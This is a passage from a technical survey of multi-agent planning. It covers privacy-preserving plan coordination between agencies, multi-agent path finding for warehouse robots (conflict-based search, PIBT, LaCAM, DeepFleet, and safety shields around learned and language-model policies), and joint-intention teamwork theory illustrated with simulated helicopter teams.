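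Plan merging coordinates agents after each has made a plan for its own goals. It can add waiting steps, as in Durfee's method, and remove duplicated work. For example, if both agencies planned to fetch the same crate, it could cancel one trip. But in the delivery example, neither agency has its own plan that ends with a finished product, so there is nothing to merge. Merging can fix conflicts between plans, but it is poor at discovering that an agent needs help. Torreño, Onaindia and Sapena (2014) add in *FMAP* that merging may require exponentially many ordering constraints when agents' plans are tightly coupled.

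Merging works better if the agents first share the public part of each action. The public part of "unload at the storage facility" leaves out the truck and includes only the result, that the package is at the facility. Agency 2 can put this action into its own plan and leave the driving to Agency 1. In the planner PSM, each agent builds a set of plans, and the agents exchange the public parts until they find a sequence of public actions that works for all of them.

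Other planners coordinate during planning. In MAFS, each agent searches forward from the starting situation using its own actions. When it tries a public action, it sends the resulting situation to the others, who continue the search from there. Agency 1 can therefore explore its roads in private and send a message only when its search reaches a situation with the package at the storage facility. In FMAP, the agents jointly pick the most promising unfinished plan, and each suggests ways to extend it. Both methods can handle goals that need several agents, because the agents learn what the others need as they search. However, both require many messages, and in tests of FMAP, communication took more time than anything else.

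### The 2015 competition

*Competition of Distributed and Multiagent Planners (CoDMAP)* (Štolba, Komenda and Kovacs, 2016) reports on a competition that tested planners on 240 problems, 20 from each of 12 domains such as logistics, planetary rovers and taxis. Planners had 30 minutes per problem and could use four processor cores and 8 GB of memory per machine. The organisers checked the plans with a separate program.

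In the centralised track, everything ran on one machine and the organisers did not enforce privacy. Eight teams entered 12 planners. In the distributed track, each agent ran on its own machine with only its own part of the problem, and had to communicate over a network without revealing its private data. Only three teams entered, with one planner each.

| Track | Planner | Problems solved (of 240) |
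|---|---|---|
| Centralised | ADP | 222 |
| Centralised | MAP-LAPKT | 216 |
| Centralised | CMAP | 210 |
| Distributed | PSM | 180 |
| Distributed | MAPlan | 174 |
| Distributed | MH-FMAP | 107 |

The leading centralised planners worked with the whole problem in one place. ADP ignores privacy and divides the problem into agents itself, while MAP-LAPKT and CMAP convert the team's problem into one for a single planner.

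Torreño and colleagues cite the gap between the tracks as evidence that communication between machines reduces performance. This probably explains only part of the gap, because most of the centralised planners did not enter the distributed track. PSM entered both and solved about 70 per cent of the problems on one machine and 75 per cent when distributed, though it had more hardware in the distributed track. Much of the gap may therefore reflect the advantage of pooling information rather than the effect of sending messages.

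The competition also left out several difficulties of real deliveries. Actions always had their expected effects, agents knew everything except each other's private facts, and planning ended before execution began. All the agents were cooperative, and people had written their action descriptions by hand.

### What agents can infer from messages

A planner has *weak privacy* if its agents never explicitly send the names or values of private facts or the names of private actions. Most of the privacy-preserving planners in the 2017 survey offer only weak privacy. Agency 1 could satisfy the definition by replacing every place and truck name with a random string and sending Agency 2 its complete model. Agency 2 would not learn the names, but it could count the trucks and see how the roads connect. Beimel and Brafman give the example of a producer that expects its suppliers to work for nobody else.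 A supplier that disguised its model this way would hide the names of its other customers but reveal that they exist.

*Strong privacy* means that agents, even if they pool their knowledge, can deduce nothing beyond what follows from their own private information and the public parts of the problem and the final plan. Beimel and Brafman assume that agents are "honest, but curious", meaning that they follow the procedure correctly but try to learn what they can from it.

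Agents can reveal a lot through messages that contain no private facts. *Privacy Leakage of Search-Based Multi-Agent Planning Algorithms* (Štolba, Fišer and Komenda, 2019) gives the example of a drone that has to survey two locations and refuel at a partner's base. The drone is meant to hide which locations it has surveyed, and the base is meant to hide its fuel supplies. The only public facts are whether the drone has fuel and whether the mission is complete.

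Suppose they plan with MAFS and the drone sends the base two situations that look identical, with no fuel and the mission incomplete. Each message carries an identifier that lets the drone recover its private facts later. Because the two identifiers differ, the base can infer that the drone has used its fuel in ways that lead to different private results. It also learns that the drone can do a survey at the start but cannot yet complete the mission. The public part of the problem and the final plan alone allow about 32,000 models of the drone's hidden actions. The messages reduce that to about 8,000, so the drone has leaked two bits of information.

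Secure-MAFS reduces this leak by never sending two situations that differ only in the sender's private facts. Beimel and Brafman proved that, in a version where agents send messages in fixed rounds, the other agents learn at most which sequences of public actions are possible and what public situations they lead to. From this, the base could still work out, for example, that the drone must make at least two surveys before completing its mission.

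Štolba and colleagues compared the two methods on the competition's 12 domains and the drone problems, simulating Secure-MAFS by deleting the messages it would not have sent. By their measure, which is a lower bound on the true leak, Secure-MAFS leaked only about 15 per cent less overall. The reduction was only about 6 per cent in logistics, the domain closest to the delivery example, and there was none in seven of the 13 domains.

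Tožička, Štolba and Komenda (2017) showed in *The Limits of Strong Privacy Preserving Multi-Agent Planning* that a wide class of planning algorithms cannot be strongly private, efficient and complete (guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists) all at once. One response is to use cryptography for the most sensitive step. Bumbálek, Štolba and Komenda did this for PSM in *Secure Multi-agent Planning via Sharemind* and found that it remained competitive, though they do not claim full strong privacy.

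Another response is to protect only certain information. Some planners hide just the number of objects, such as an agency's trucks. *Privacy Preserving Multi Agent Path Finding* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that must move without colliding. At any time step, other agents should be unable to narrow an agent's position down to fewer than *k* possibilities.

Data that companies hide from each other can also be hidden from an overseer. A person who monitors only the messages about the final delivery plan sees four public steps and none of the driving, so they would not know if truck 1's route broke a safety rule. To detect this, the overseer would need access to each agency's private plan, or the designer would have to make the safety-relevant facts public. Making those facts public also lets the other agents see the violation, but it can increase coupling, as the shared fuel allowance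 does.

### Letting a language model write the problem

Classical planners need a formal description of every action, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which extends the STRIPS notation. *Tensor-Coord* (2026) calls this requirement their fundamental limitation, because experts have to write the description by hand and people cannot give instructions in ordinary language. Several groups have tried having a language model translate the instructions into a formal problem for a classical planner to solve.

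*LaMMA-P* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) combines language models with a classical planner to coordinate household robots. A language model splits an instruction into subtasks, assigns them to robots according to their skills, and writes a PDDL problem for each robot. The classical planner, Fast Downward, tries to solve each problem, and a language model takes over if it fails. The language model then merges the robots' plans and decides which steps can run in parallel. On 70 simulated tasks with two to four robots, the system's success rate was about twice that of earlier planners based on language models.

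In this form of plan merging, a language model combines the robots' plans. The planner and its validator work on each robot's plan separately, so they do not guarantee that the plans fit together. Even if each plan is valid by itself, the language model could combine them so that one robot closes the fridge just before another arrives with the food.

In *PIP-LLM*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to an earlier step, splitting tasks according to the wording of the instruction. "Put five apples in the fridge" looks like five subtasks, but a robot that can carry two apples at once doesn't need five trips. Their language model writes a single problem for the whole team without mentioning particular robots. A classical planner solves it, and another program works out which steps depend on each other. An optimiser then assigns robots to each step, minimising first the longest trip and then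 the total distance. In simulations, their method succeeded more often and required less travel than the systems they compared it with.

However, the method for finding dependencies may have a gap. As published, it links each step only to the *latest* earlier step it depends on. Suppose the plan is to slice an apple, open the fridge and then put the apple away. The last step depends on both of the others, but the program records only its link to opening the fridge. Unless something else makes the robots wait, one robot could try to put the apple away before another has finished slicing it.

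Both systems still rely on a supplied description of what the robots or the team can do. The language model writes the objects, the starting situation and the goal, and any of these can be wrong. A validator can check whether a plan achieves the written goal, but not whether that goal matches the instruction. If the model lists only four of the five apples, a valid plan will leave one on the table.

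Newer systems split the writing and checking among more agents. In *D-VLC* (2026), a leader model divides a mission among robots according to their declared sensors and abilities, and the other robots review its proposal. In *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), a trained orchestrator chooses among specialised agents that repair a PDDL problem or plan. One enforces a proper multi-agent structure, and another uses Fast Downward to fill gaps in an unfinished plan.

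These designs do little to protect the privacy that motivated much of the earlier research. In PIP-LLM, one model describes the whole team's problem, and in D-VLC, the robots share a record of each robot's abilities. This is reasonable when all the robots have the same owner, but the two transport agencies would have to either trust whoever runs the model with their road maps or go back to a method in which each agency plans its own part.

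The lesson about coupling has carried over better. *Combining Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Solving Relational Multiagent Domains* (2025) uses a planner to divide a joint plan among learning agents, and assigns causally linked steps to the same agent. This avoids hand-overs between agents that are still learning their parts, though it can leave one agent with most of the work. Experiments are needed to show whether loose coupling helps teams of language-model agents as much as the 2008 bound suggests, since the bound concerns the computation needed to find a plan and doesn't cover how reliably agents carry it out.

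Language models may also need less help from classical planners than they once did. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that the best models have caught up with dedicated planning programs. Even if a language model wrote every plan, a formal description would still be useful, because a simple program can use it to check step by step that each action's preconditions hold. For a joint plan, this check has to cover the merged plan as well as each agent's part.

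## Warehouse robots: arbitration over shared space

The two transport agencies could plan mostly on their own because each had private roads. Warehouse robots all share the same floor, and only one robot can occupy a cell at a time. Nearly every move is therefore a public action in Brafman and Domshlak's sense, and most of the planning is arbitration over which robot gets which cell and when.

The standard version of this problem is *multi-agent path finding*. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) defines its terms. The floor is a graph, usually a grid of cells, and time advances in steps. Each robot has a start and a target, and in each step it either waits or moves to a neighbouring cell. In a valid plan, no two robots are in the same cell at the same time, and no two swap neighbouring cells in one step, since they would have to drive through each other. Most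 search methods allow a robot to enter a cell just as another leaves it. A robot that has arrived usually stays at its target, where it is an obstacle to the others.

Researchers measure a plan either by its sum of costs, which adds up the steps each robot needs to reach its target and stay there, or by its makespan, the number of steps until the last robot arrives. In a working warehouse, a robot gets a new target whenever it reaches the old one, so planning continues as long as the warehouse runs.

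### Two robots in a corridor

A corridor has five cells and a side bay at cell 3. Robot A starts in cell 1 and has to reach cell 5, while robot B has to get from cell 5 to cell 1.

```
          [bay]
[1]  [2]  [3]  [4]  [5]
 A                   B
```

The simplest method is *prioritised planning*. One robot plans its shortest path and enters it in a reservation table, which records the cell the robot will occupy at each time. The next robot then plans around those reservations. If A goes first, it reserves cell 2 at time 1, cell 3 at time 2, cell 4 at time 3, and cell 5 from time 4 onwards. B needs three steps to get into the bay, but A reaches cell 3 in two. B can't stay in cell 5 either, because A will park there, so B has no valid path. Planning B first fails in the same way.

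A solution exists, but it requires the first robot to wait a step, and because that robot plans before the other, it has no information that would make it wait. Prioritised planning is still popular because it takes little compute, and *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) describes a condition under which it always works. Every robot must have a path that avoids all the other robots' starts and targets. A designer can arrange this by putting the parking places off the main lanes, though this is difficult on a crowded floor. The corridor violates the condition because each robot's target is the other's start.

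### How hard the problem is

The obvious way to find the best plan is to search over the positions of all the robots at once. On a grid, each robot can wait or move in up to four directions, so 20 robots have up to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, joint moves per step.

Cleverer methods avoid much of this work, but the problem is still hard. Finding a valid plan is fairly easy if robots can drive both ways between cells, because the time needed grows at most with the cube of the number of cells. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, whether "best" means the lowest sum of costs or the shortest makespan, and Okumura and colleagues cite proofs that this remains true on planar graphs and on grids. Guaranteeing a makespan within any fixed factor below 4/3 of the shortest possible is also NP-hard.

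Much of the difficulty comes from giving each robot its own target. If any robot may go to any target, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, as Sharon, Stern and colleagues (2015) note in *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding*. In the corridor, the robots would not have to move, because both ends are already occupied. A warehouse can sometimes use this when its robots are empty and interchangeable, but not when a particular shelf has to reach a particular worker. Task allocation and arbitration are therefore harder to separate in practice than the field's division into phases suggests.

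### Conflict-based search

Sharon and colleagues' method, *conflict-based search*, finds a plan with the lowest total travel time without searching every combination of robot positions. Each robot first plans alone. The program then looks for a collision in the combined plan. At most one of the two robots can occupy the cell at that time, so the program splits the problem into two versions, one that bans the first robot from the cell at that time and one that bans the second. Only the banned robot has to replan, and if it has several equally fast paths, it takes one with the fewest collisions with other robots' paths. The program always continues with the version that has the lowest total travel time, and it stops when that version has no collisions.

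In the corridor, one line of splits goes like this:

| New ban | A's path | B's path | Total cost | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1–2–3–4–5 | 5–4–3–2–1 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Both in cell 3 at time 2 |
| A may not be in cell 3 at time 2 | 1–2–2–3–4–5 | 5–4–3–2–1 | 5 + 4 = 9 | They swap cells 2 and 3 between times 2 and 3 |
| B may not move from cell 3 to cell 2 between times 2 and 3 | 1–2–2–3–4–5 | 5–4–3–3–2–1 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Both in cell 3 at time 3 |
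| B may not be in cell 3 at time 3 | 1–2–2–3–4–5 | 5–4–3–bay–3–2–1 | 5 + 6 = 11 | None |

The program also has to examine the alternatives. Banning B at the first collision gives a mirror image of the second row, again with cost 9. Each of these two versions splits into two with cost 10, and each of those four splits into two with cost 11. For example, if the program responds to the second collision by stopping A from entering cell 3, A waits another step in cell 2, where B runs into it. Of the eight versions with cost 11, only the plan in the table and its mirror image, in which A uses the bay, are free of collisions.

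By then the program has split every version with fewer than 11 total steps, so no better plan can exist. Splitting never discards all the good plans, because any valid plan obeys at least one of the two bans at every split. A direct argument also gives 11. The robot that uses the bay can't be in it before time 3, so the other robot can't enter cell 3 before then and needs at least five steps. The robot that uses the bay needs at least six, because going into the bay and out again adds two steps to its original four.

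In this plan, A enters cell 3 in the same step that B leaves it, so they collide if B is late. Stern and colleagues describe *k-robust* plans, which leave a large enough gap that robots can run up to *k* steps late without colliding. If each cell in the corridor has to stay empty for one step between robots, the lowest possible total rises from 11 to 14.

Conflict-based search can also be slow. In the corridor, each time step added to the robots' combined total doubles the number of versions. If the corridor had nine cells and the bay was at cell 2, the best plan would take seven more time steps than the two shortest paths combined, and if the doubling continued, the search would reach 128 versions at that level instead of eight. Li, Harabor and colleagues (2021) call this corridor symmetry in *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search*. Open floors cause a similar problem.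 When two robots cross an open rectangle, each may have many equally short paths, and every combination may collide. One robot only has to wait for one time step, but the program can only prove this by ruling out all the combinations, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the rectangle.

Li and colleagues added rules that detect such patterns and resolve each with a single split. This reduced the number of versions the program had to examine by a factor of up to 10,000. Even so, methods that guarantee the best plan struggle to plan quickly for a few hundred robots.

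### PIBT and LaCAM

Most practical methods for large fleets give up that guarantee. Okumura and colleagues' PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking) plans only one step ahead. Robots that have gone longest without reaching their targets have the highest priority, and they choose first:

1. A robot picks the neighbouring cell that brings it closest to its target.
2. If a lower-priority robot is in that cell, that robot temporarily inherits the higher priority and has to choose its own next cell immediately. It may in turn push another robot, and so on down a chain.
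3. If the last robot in the chain has nowhere to go, the robots before it try their next-best cells, and stay where they are if nothing else works.

Okumura and colleagues proved that every robot reaches its target in finite time if every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop, because the robot with the highest priority can then always push the others around the loop. Once it arrives, its priority drops and another robot gets the highest priority. The proof doesn't guarantee that all the robots will ever be at their targets simultaneously, but this rarely matters in a warehouse that assigns new targets on arrival.

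PIBT gets stuck in the corridor because the corridor has no loops. If A has priority, it drives to cell 3 while B waits in cell 4. A then pushes B back into cell 5 and follows it to cell 4. B now has no way out, and A keeps its priority because it hasn't reached its goal, so neither robot moves again. In a real warehouse, the guarantee holds only if the aisles connect at both ends.

In return, PIBT is fast. On an ordinary laptop, it planned paths for 1,000 robots on a map with about 43,000 cells within five seconds, and the plans were on average less than 1.5 times as long as the best possible. But the method assumes that a robot due to leave its cell will be gone by the next step. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out that this is false for robots that have to turn on the spot before driving off, and proposes a modified version for them.

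*LaCAM* (Okumura, 2022) uses PIBT inside a broader search that can get out of dead ends. LaCAM (lazy constraints addition search) searches over arrangements, each of which gives the positions of all the robots. PIBT generates a promising next arrangement. If that arrangement has already been visited, LaCAM adds a requirement, such as "A must go into the bay", and runs PIBT again. It adds these requirements one at a time and only when needed, so it usually avoids listing the enormous number of joint moves.

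If LaCAM keeps searching, however, it will eventually try every arrangement the robots can reach. It is therefore complete, and it reports when no plan exists. Two robots on the corridor's six cells have only 30 possible arrangements, so LaCAM is certain to quickly find a way past PIBT's dead end. With hundreds of robots, the guarantee still holds in theory, but the worst case would take far longer than anyone could wait.

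In Okumura's tests on six small but awkward maps, LaCAM solved all six, prioritised planning solved one, and PIBT on its own solved none. LaCAM's plans can be poor, though. On one map, it typically took 34 milliseconds to find a plan that scored 1,752, where lower is better, while an exhaustive search took 18 seconds to find the best plan, which scored 121. On a larger and more typical test, with 400 robots on a 32-by-32 grid where a fifth of the cells were blocked, LaCAM solved every case in a median time of one second. Most competing methods failed to do so within 30 seconds.

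A later version, LaCAM\*, reduces the problem of poor plans by continuing to search after it finds its first plan. *Engineering LaCAM* (2023) explains that it also reconnects arrangements when it finds a better route between them. *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2023) describes the result as "eventually optimal". A warehouse can start with whatever plan is ready at the deadline and use any remaining time to improve it.

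### Social laws

Designers can also settle many conflicts before any robot starts moving. In 1995, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed *social laws*, rules fixed in advance that let each agent reach its goal whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A social law can include a convention such as driving on the right, but agreeing on a convention is not enough. The law must keep agents from blocking one another while leaving each enough freedom to reach its goal.

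One-way lanes are the usual example. If every robot in an aisle drives in the same direction, two robots can't meet head-on, and no robot has to know another's route. But a one-way rule in the five-cell corridor would make either A's or B's target unreachable, so it would fail as a social law. A designer would have to add a second corridor for the return direction, forming a loop. This would simplify traffic but make trips longer. In a one-way loop of 20 cells, a robot that needs the cell right behind it has to drive 19 cells instead of one.

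One-way lanes also need supporting rules. A robot that parks in a lane blocks everyone behind it, and merging lanes need a right of way. Sharon and colleagues describe planners that assign directions to the rows and columns of a grid and then search for paths that follow them. This reduces conflicts and the number of options to search, and it works well in large open areas, but robots can still deadlock at bottlenecks. Okumura and colleagues' list of hardness results includes one for networks of one-way lanes, where even finding a valid plan is NP-complete in general. The problem becomes tractable on layouts where every cell is reachable from every other and no single cell is a bottleneck.

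A social law needs no messages and almost no computing while the robots are running, and people can inspect it before switching them on. But its guarantees hold only if every robot obeys it. A single robot that breaks down in a one-way lane, or a learned policy that sometimes drives the wrong way, can block robots that follow every rule.

### Amazon's fleet and the DeepFleet models

In June 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and that its fleet worked in more than 300 facilities. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* says that a single floor can have a couple of thousand robots and that the fleet already uses all the available computing time to improve its plans. Simulating thousands of robots in detail, faster than real time, would therefore take too many resources, even though Amazon knows exactly which algorithms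 its robots run.

Amazon's alternative is to train models to predict how its robots will move. *DeepFleet* (2025), by Amazon Robotics, describes four such models, trained on records of robot movements in Amazon's warehouses. The researchers gave each model the current state of a floor, had it predict the next 60 seconds, and compared the prediction with what the robots did. The test data came from seven days on seven floors that they had left out of training.

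| Model | How it represents the floor | Parameters | Position error | Error in predicted congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot with its 30 nearest robots and nearby cells and objects | 97 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Graph-floor | A network of connected cells | 13 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot with the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
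| Image-floor | A picture with one pixel per cell | 900 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |

Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose because others are in the way. The best model predicted it well from local information alone, which suggests that jams build up mostly through interactions between neighbours. The comparison is rough because the models also differed in size and amount of training data.

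Amazon also promised in its announcement that DeepFleet would cut the robots' travel time by 10 per cent, and Amazon Science credits it with making the robots' deployment 10 per cent more efficient. The experiments in *DeepFleet* measure how well the models predict the behaviour of robots that existing software controls, so they don't test either claim. Accurate predictions of congestion would still have to be turned into better routes. Amazon Science is also inconsistent about how far the work has got. Near the start, it says that DeepFleet can already help to assign tasks and route robots around congestion, but by the end it describes congestion forecasts as the initial use and assigning tasks as a longer-term goal.

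### Learned planners and shields

Other researchers have trained models to choose the robots' moves directly. Many of these models first learn to imitate a classical planner and then improve by reinforcement learning. They can react quickly and scale well in some settings, but Okumura and colleagues observe that they lack theoretical guarantees. A policy that avoided every collision in training may still cause one on a new warehouse floor.

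One remedy is to let the model make only decisions that can't cause a collision. In March 2026, researchers from MIT and the automation company Symbotic presented a system in which a neural network decides which robots should have priority and a conventional planning algorithm works out their moves. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* reports that, in simulations the researchers built themselves, the system delivered about 25 per cent more packages per robot than the methods they compared it with. If the planner rejects colliding moves under any order of priority, as PIBT does, a bad decision by the network can slow the robots down but can't cause a crash. Symbotic paid for the work, and the system is still far from use in a real warehouse.

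*DeepFleet* describes recent work that combines learning with search in other ways, such as using a learned model to guide a classical search towards promising moves. One such system, LaGAT, builds a search around a model that can also plan paths on its own.

The other remedy is a *shield*, a filter that blocks a learned policy's proposed actions when they would break a rule. DeepFleet's robot-centric model uses a simple shield in its simulations. Each robot in turn tries to reserve the cells its predicted move would cross, and waits if another robot has already reserved any of them.

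A shield has to check the actions it substitutes as well as those it blocks. Suppose robot C is right behind robot A, and both propose to move forward. If the shield approves C's move because A is about to leave, and then makes A wait because the cell ahead is taken, C will drive into A. To prevent this, the shield has to keep A's cell reserved until it has confirmed that A can leave. PIBT has the same problem with robots that have to turn before driving off.

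Even a correct shield only prevents collisions. If A and B in the corridor both use a policy that heads straight for the target, the shield stops them face to face in cells 3 and 4, and they stay there forever. Preventing this deadlock takes a planner, a social law or a policy that has learned to give way.

### GPT-4 behind a collision checker

Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2024) give figures for this kind of failure in *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Models has not Succeeded*. They had GPT-4 Turbo control all the robots on small grids. In the main version, the model chose one step at a time, and a rule-based checker sent back any step that caused a collision with another robot or an obstacle for correction. In another version, the model wrote the whole plan at once. Each setting had five scenarios, so the success rates are rough.

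| Map | Robots | Whole plan at once | One checked step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, 8 by 8 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| | 4 | 0% | 100% |
| | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| | 16 | 0% | 60% |
| Rooms, 32 by 32 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| | 4 | 0% | 80% |
| | 8 | 0% | 20% |
| Maze, 32 by 32 | 2 | 0% | 0% |

The checker accounts for only part of the difference between the columns, because planning a single step is also easier than planning the whole trip. But the checker was needed, since even in the successful runs on the map with rooms, the model averaged 1.2 attempts per step with two robots and 2.4 with eight.

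With the checker in place, collisions almost never caused a run to fail. Only one run failed because the model couldn't produce an acceptable step. In the other failed runs, the robots took far too long to arrive. In 77 per cent of the failures, they moved back and forth in the same area, and most of the rest involved very long detours. Like the shield in the corridor, the checker replaced collisions with failures to arrive.

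The checker may also have missed swaps, where two robots trade cells. A shield enforces only the rules written into it, and the paper defines a collision as two robots in the same cell at the same time. A checker that followed this definition would have approved the plan in the second row of the corridor table, where A and B drive through each other between cells 2 and 3.

These success rates from 2024 are a poor guide to what current models can do. Chen and colleagues expected them to become outdated quickly, and GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* reports that the best models have since succeeded on general planning problems, though this doesn't show that they can keep hundreds of robots from blocking one another.

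The amount of computation required is a more lasting objection to having a language model steer each robot. Chen and colleagues assumed about 250 tokens per robot per step, so 1,000 robots would need 12.5 million tokens for 50 steps (the paper gives the product as 5 million). PIBT planned complete trips for 1,000 robots on a laptop in seconds. A language-model agent with access to tools would do better to call such a planner. Chen and colleagues saw a paradox in this, because a tool that resolves all the conflicts leaves the language model with nothing to add to the path finding. This is no drawback for a warehouse operator, because the model can still interpret instructions or decide which orders are urgent while a program with known guarantees keeps the robots apart.

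## Simulated helicopter teams: what it takes to share a goal

A warehouse robot that reaches its target has done its job, even if another robot is stuck. On a joint mission, however, one member's work can be useless or dangerous if the others have stopped. In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Southern California built teams for such missions in military training simulations. One team was a company of up to eight attack helicopters, each flown by its own program. The company had to fly to a holding point, wait while one or two scouts checked the battle position, attack, and return to base together.

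The researchers wrote the coordination rules by hand, such as a rule that scouts report when they have finished. This worked with two or three helicopters and few enemy vehicles. With more helicopters and harder missions, the teams failed in ways that Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), lists:

- The commander broke off an attack and flew home alone, leaving the company at the battle position.
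- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.
- One pilot processed its orders before the others and set off without them.
- One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle on the route but didn't tell the others, so the company planned a needless detour.
- Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, but the company did not conclude that the mission was over.

At first, Tambe added more special rules. But someone had to see a failure before he could add a rule to prevent it, and the rules were of no use in other kinds of mission. STEAM, the system that replaced them, has general rules about what teammates owe one another.

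### Why matching goals are not enough

STEAM is based on the theory of joint intentions, which *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) sets out in formal logic. A program's beliefs are what it has recorded as true, and its goals are what it is trying to bring about. The theory's standard example, also used in *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991), contrasts ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but they are not a team.

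Suppose driver A is leading driver B until B recognises the way home. Both intend this, and each knows the other does. If A realises it doesn't know where B lives, it has to give up the intention to lead, and nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding off. The convoy can fail even if neither driver gives up. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to pull over.

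The theory's answer is the *joint persistent goal*. It relies on *mutual belief*, which means that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. In Tambe's version, a team has a joint persistent goal *p*, held for a reason *q*, if three conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that they all want *p* to become true.
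3. They mutually believe that each of them holds *p* as a *weak goal*, and will do so until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. It is irrelevant if *q* no longer holds.

A member holds *p* as a weak goal if it is pursuing *p* in the normal way, or if it has privately discovered that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and is committed to making this belief mutual (the duty to inform).

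Under Levesque and colleagues' definition, a member's private discovery that *p* is impossible ends the joint goal, but that member must still tell the others. A simpler definition, requiring every member to pursue *p* until all of them agree to stop, would be violated by the first such discovery, because a member can't rationally keep pursuing a goal it finds impossible. The duty to tell the others lets teammates keep working without constantly checking on each other. They also can't quit just because they suspect that someone else has.

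### One mission, with and without these commitments

| Event | Early version | With joint persistent goals |
|---|---|---|
| Orders arrive | The first pilot to process them leaves alone | The leader proposes the mission, and nobody leaves until every pilot has confirmed |
| One pilot destroys the vehicle on the route | The company plans a detour | The pilot reports that the detour is now *irrelevant* |
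| The pilots run out of ammunition | The company carries on | Each pilot reports its own state, and the company concludes that the attack is *impossible* |
| The commander ends the attack | It flies home alone | It must tell the company before it leaves |

The crashed scout can't report anything, so the duty to inform doesn't help in that case. STEAM therefore records how each stage of the mission depends on team members' roles. Scouting needs both a scout and the helicopters that wait for it, so it becomes impossible if either is missing. The attack remains possible as long as one pilot can fight.

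When a failed role makes a stage impossible, repairing the team becomes a new joint goal. The members look for a helicopter or group of helicopters that can do the missing job and is not already in a critical role. The replacement announces that it is taking over and drops its old duties. If they find no suitable replacement, the company returns to base instead of waiting forever.

### Plans with gaps in them

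A joint goal doesn't settle how the team will reach it. Two pilots committed to the same mission could choose approaches that cancel each other out. The SharedPlans theory of Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, deals with this by requiring agreement on a method, which they call a recipe. A group has a *full SharedPlan* to do something when:

- the members mutually believe that each intends the group to do it;
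- they mutually believe in the same recipe;
- for each step, some member or subgroup has a full plan of its own;
- the others believe that this member or subgroup has a way to do the step, and intend that it succeed. They don't need to know the details.

An agent can "intend that" a teammate succeed without intending to do the teammate's job. The helicopters at the holding point don't scout, but they intend that the scouts succeed. If a waiting helicopter sees a threat on the scouts' route, this intention gives it a reason to warn them, unless the warning would conflict with an earlier commitment.

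Teams seldom have a full SharedPlan. In a *partial* one, the recipe may lack steps, some steps may be unassigned, or members may not yet know what the others believe. The group fills these gaps as it goes. If nobody has the scouting job, for example, every member still intends that somebody do it, which can lead one of them to volunteer.

The two theories also give different reasons for communicating. A joint persistent goal directly requires a scout to announce that scouting is over. Under SharedPlans, the scout has to infer that it should announce this, because it intends that the company attack next and the company can't do so until it knows the scouting is finished. This takes more reasoning, but it can also show the scout what to say, since the attackers need the enemy's position as well. STEAM uses the direct rule, and designers list any extra information that the next step needs. STEAM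 also takes from SharedPlans the idea of building agreement step by step, with a joint intention for each step that involves the whole team or a subgroup.

### When a message is worth sending

If the pilots announced the start and end of every shared step, they would flood the radio and might reveal themselves to an enemy. STEAM therefore compares the cost of a message with the expected cost of silence. An agent that learns that a step is over sends a message only if

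τ · *C*ₘ > *C*

where τ is the probability that the teammates don't already know, *C*ₘ is the penalty if the team falls out of step, and *C* is the cost of the message. In good visibility, pilots don't report passing a waypoint, because the others can see it and a mistake would do little harm. They do report enemy tanks. The others have probably seen the tanks too, but the penalty is severe if they haven't.

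Sometimes an agent isn't sure that the step is over. If the probability that it is over is δ, and a false alarm costs *C*ₙ, the condition becomes

δ · τ · *C*ₘ > *C* + (1 − δ) · *C*ₙ

Suppose τ is 0.2, the penalty is 100 and a message costs 5. A pilot that is certain sends the message, because 20 is more than 5. If δ is 0.5 and a false alarm costs 20, the left side falls to 10 and the right side rises to 15, so the pilot doesn't tell the company to stop. It can still send a milder warning that the step is under threat. The warning has no false-alarm cost, so it is worth sending if it prevents most of the harm.

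In practice, STEAM used only the values "low", "medium" and "high". The designers supplied the costs, and the agents estimated the probabilities, partly by assuming that teammates in the same place could see the same things. The quality of the rule's decisions therefore depends on the accuracy of these estimates.

### Tests in combat and soccer

According to Tambe, STEAM avoided almost all of the earlier failures in benchmark runs, and its teams took part in about ten military exercises. To test the message rule, Tambe compared three versions of a four-helicopter team under six sets of conditions, such as poor visibility or a higher penalty for sending messages. The first version followed the rule, the second always sent messages, and the third sent them only when the penalty for silence was high. The first two completed the mission every time, but the second sent 10 to 20 times as many messages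 as the first. The third got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions.

On a second kind of mission, escorting troop transports, a similarly quiet team succeeded with only one or two messages, but it went wrong when the transports arrived late. The message rule therefore still sent more messages than that mission needed when all went well, and the extra ones protected against problems such as late transports.

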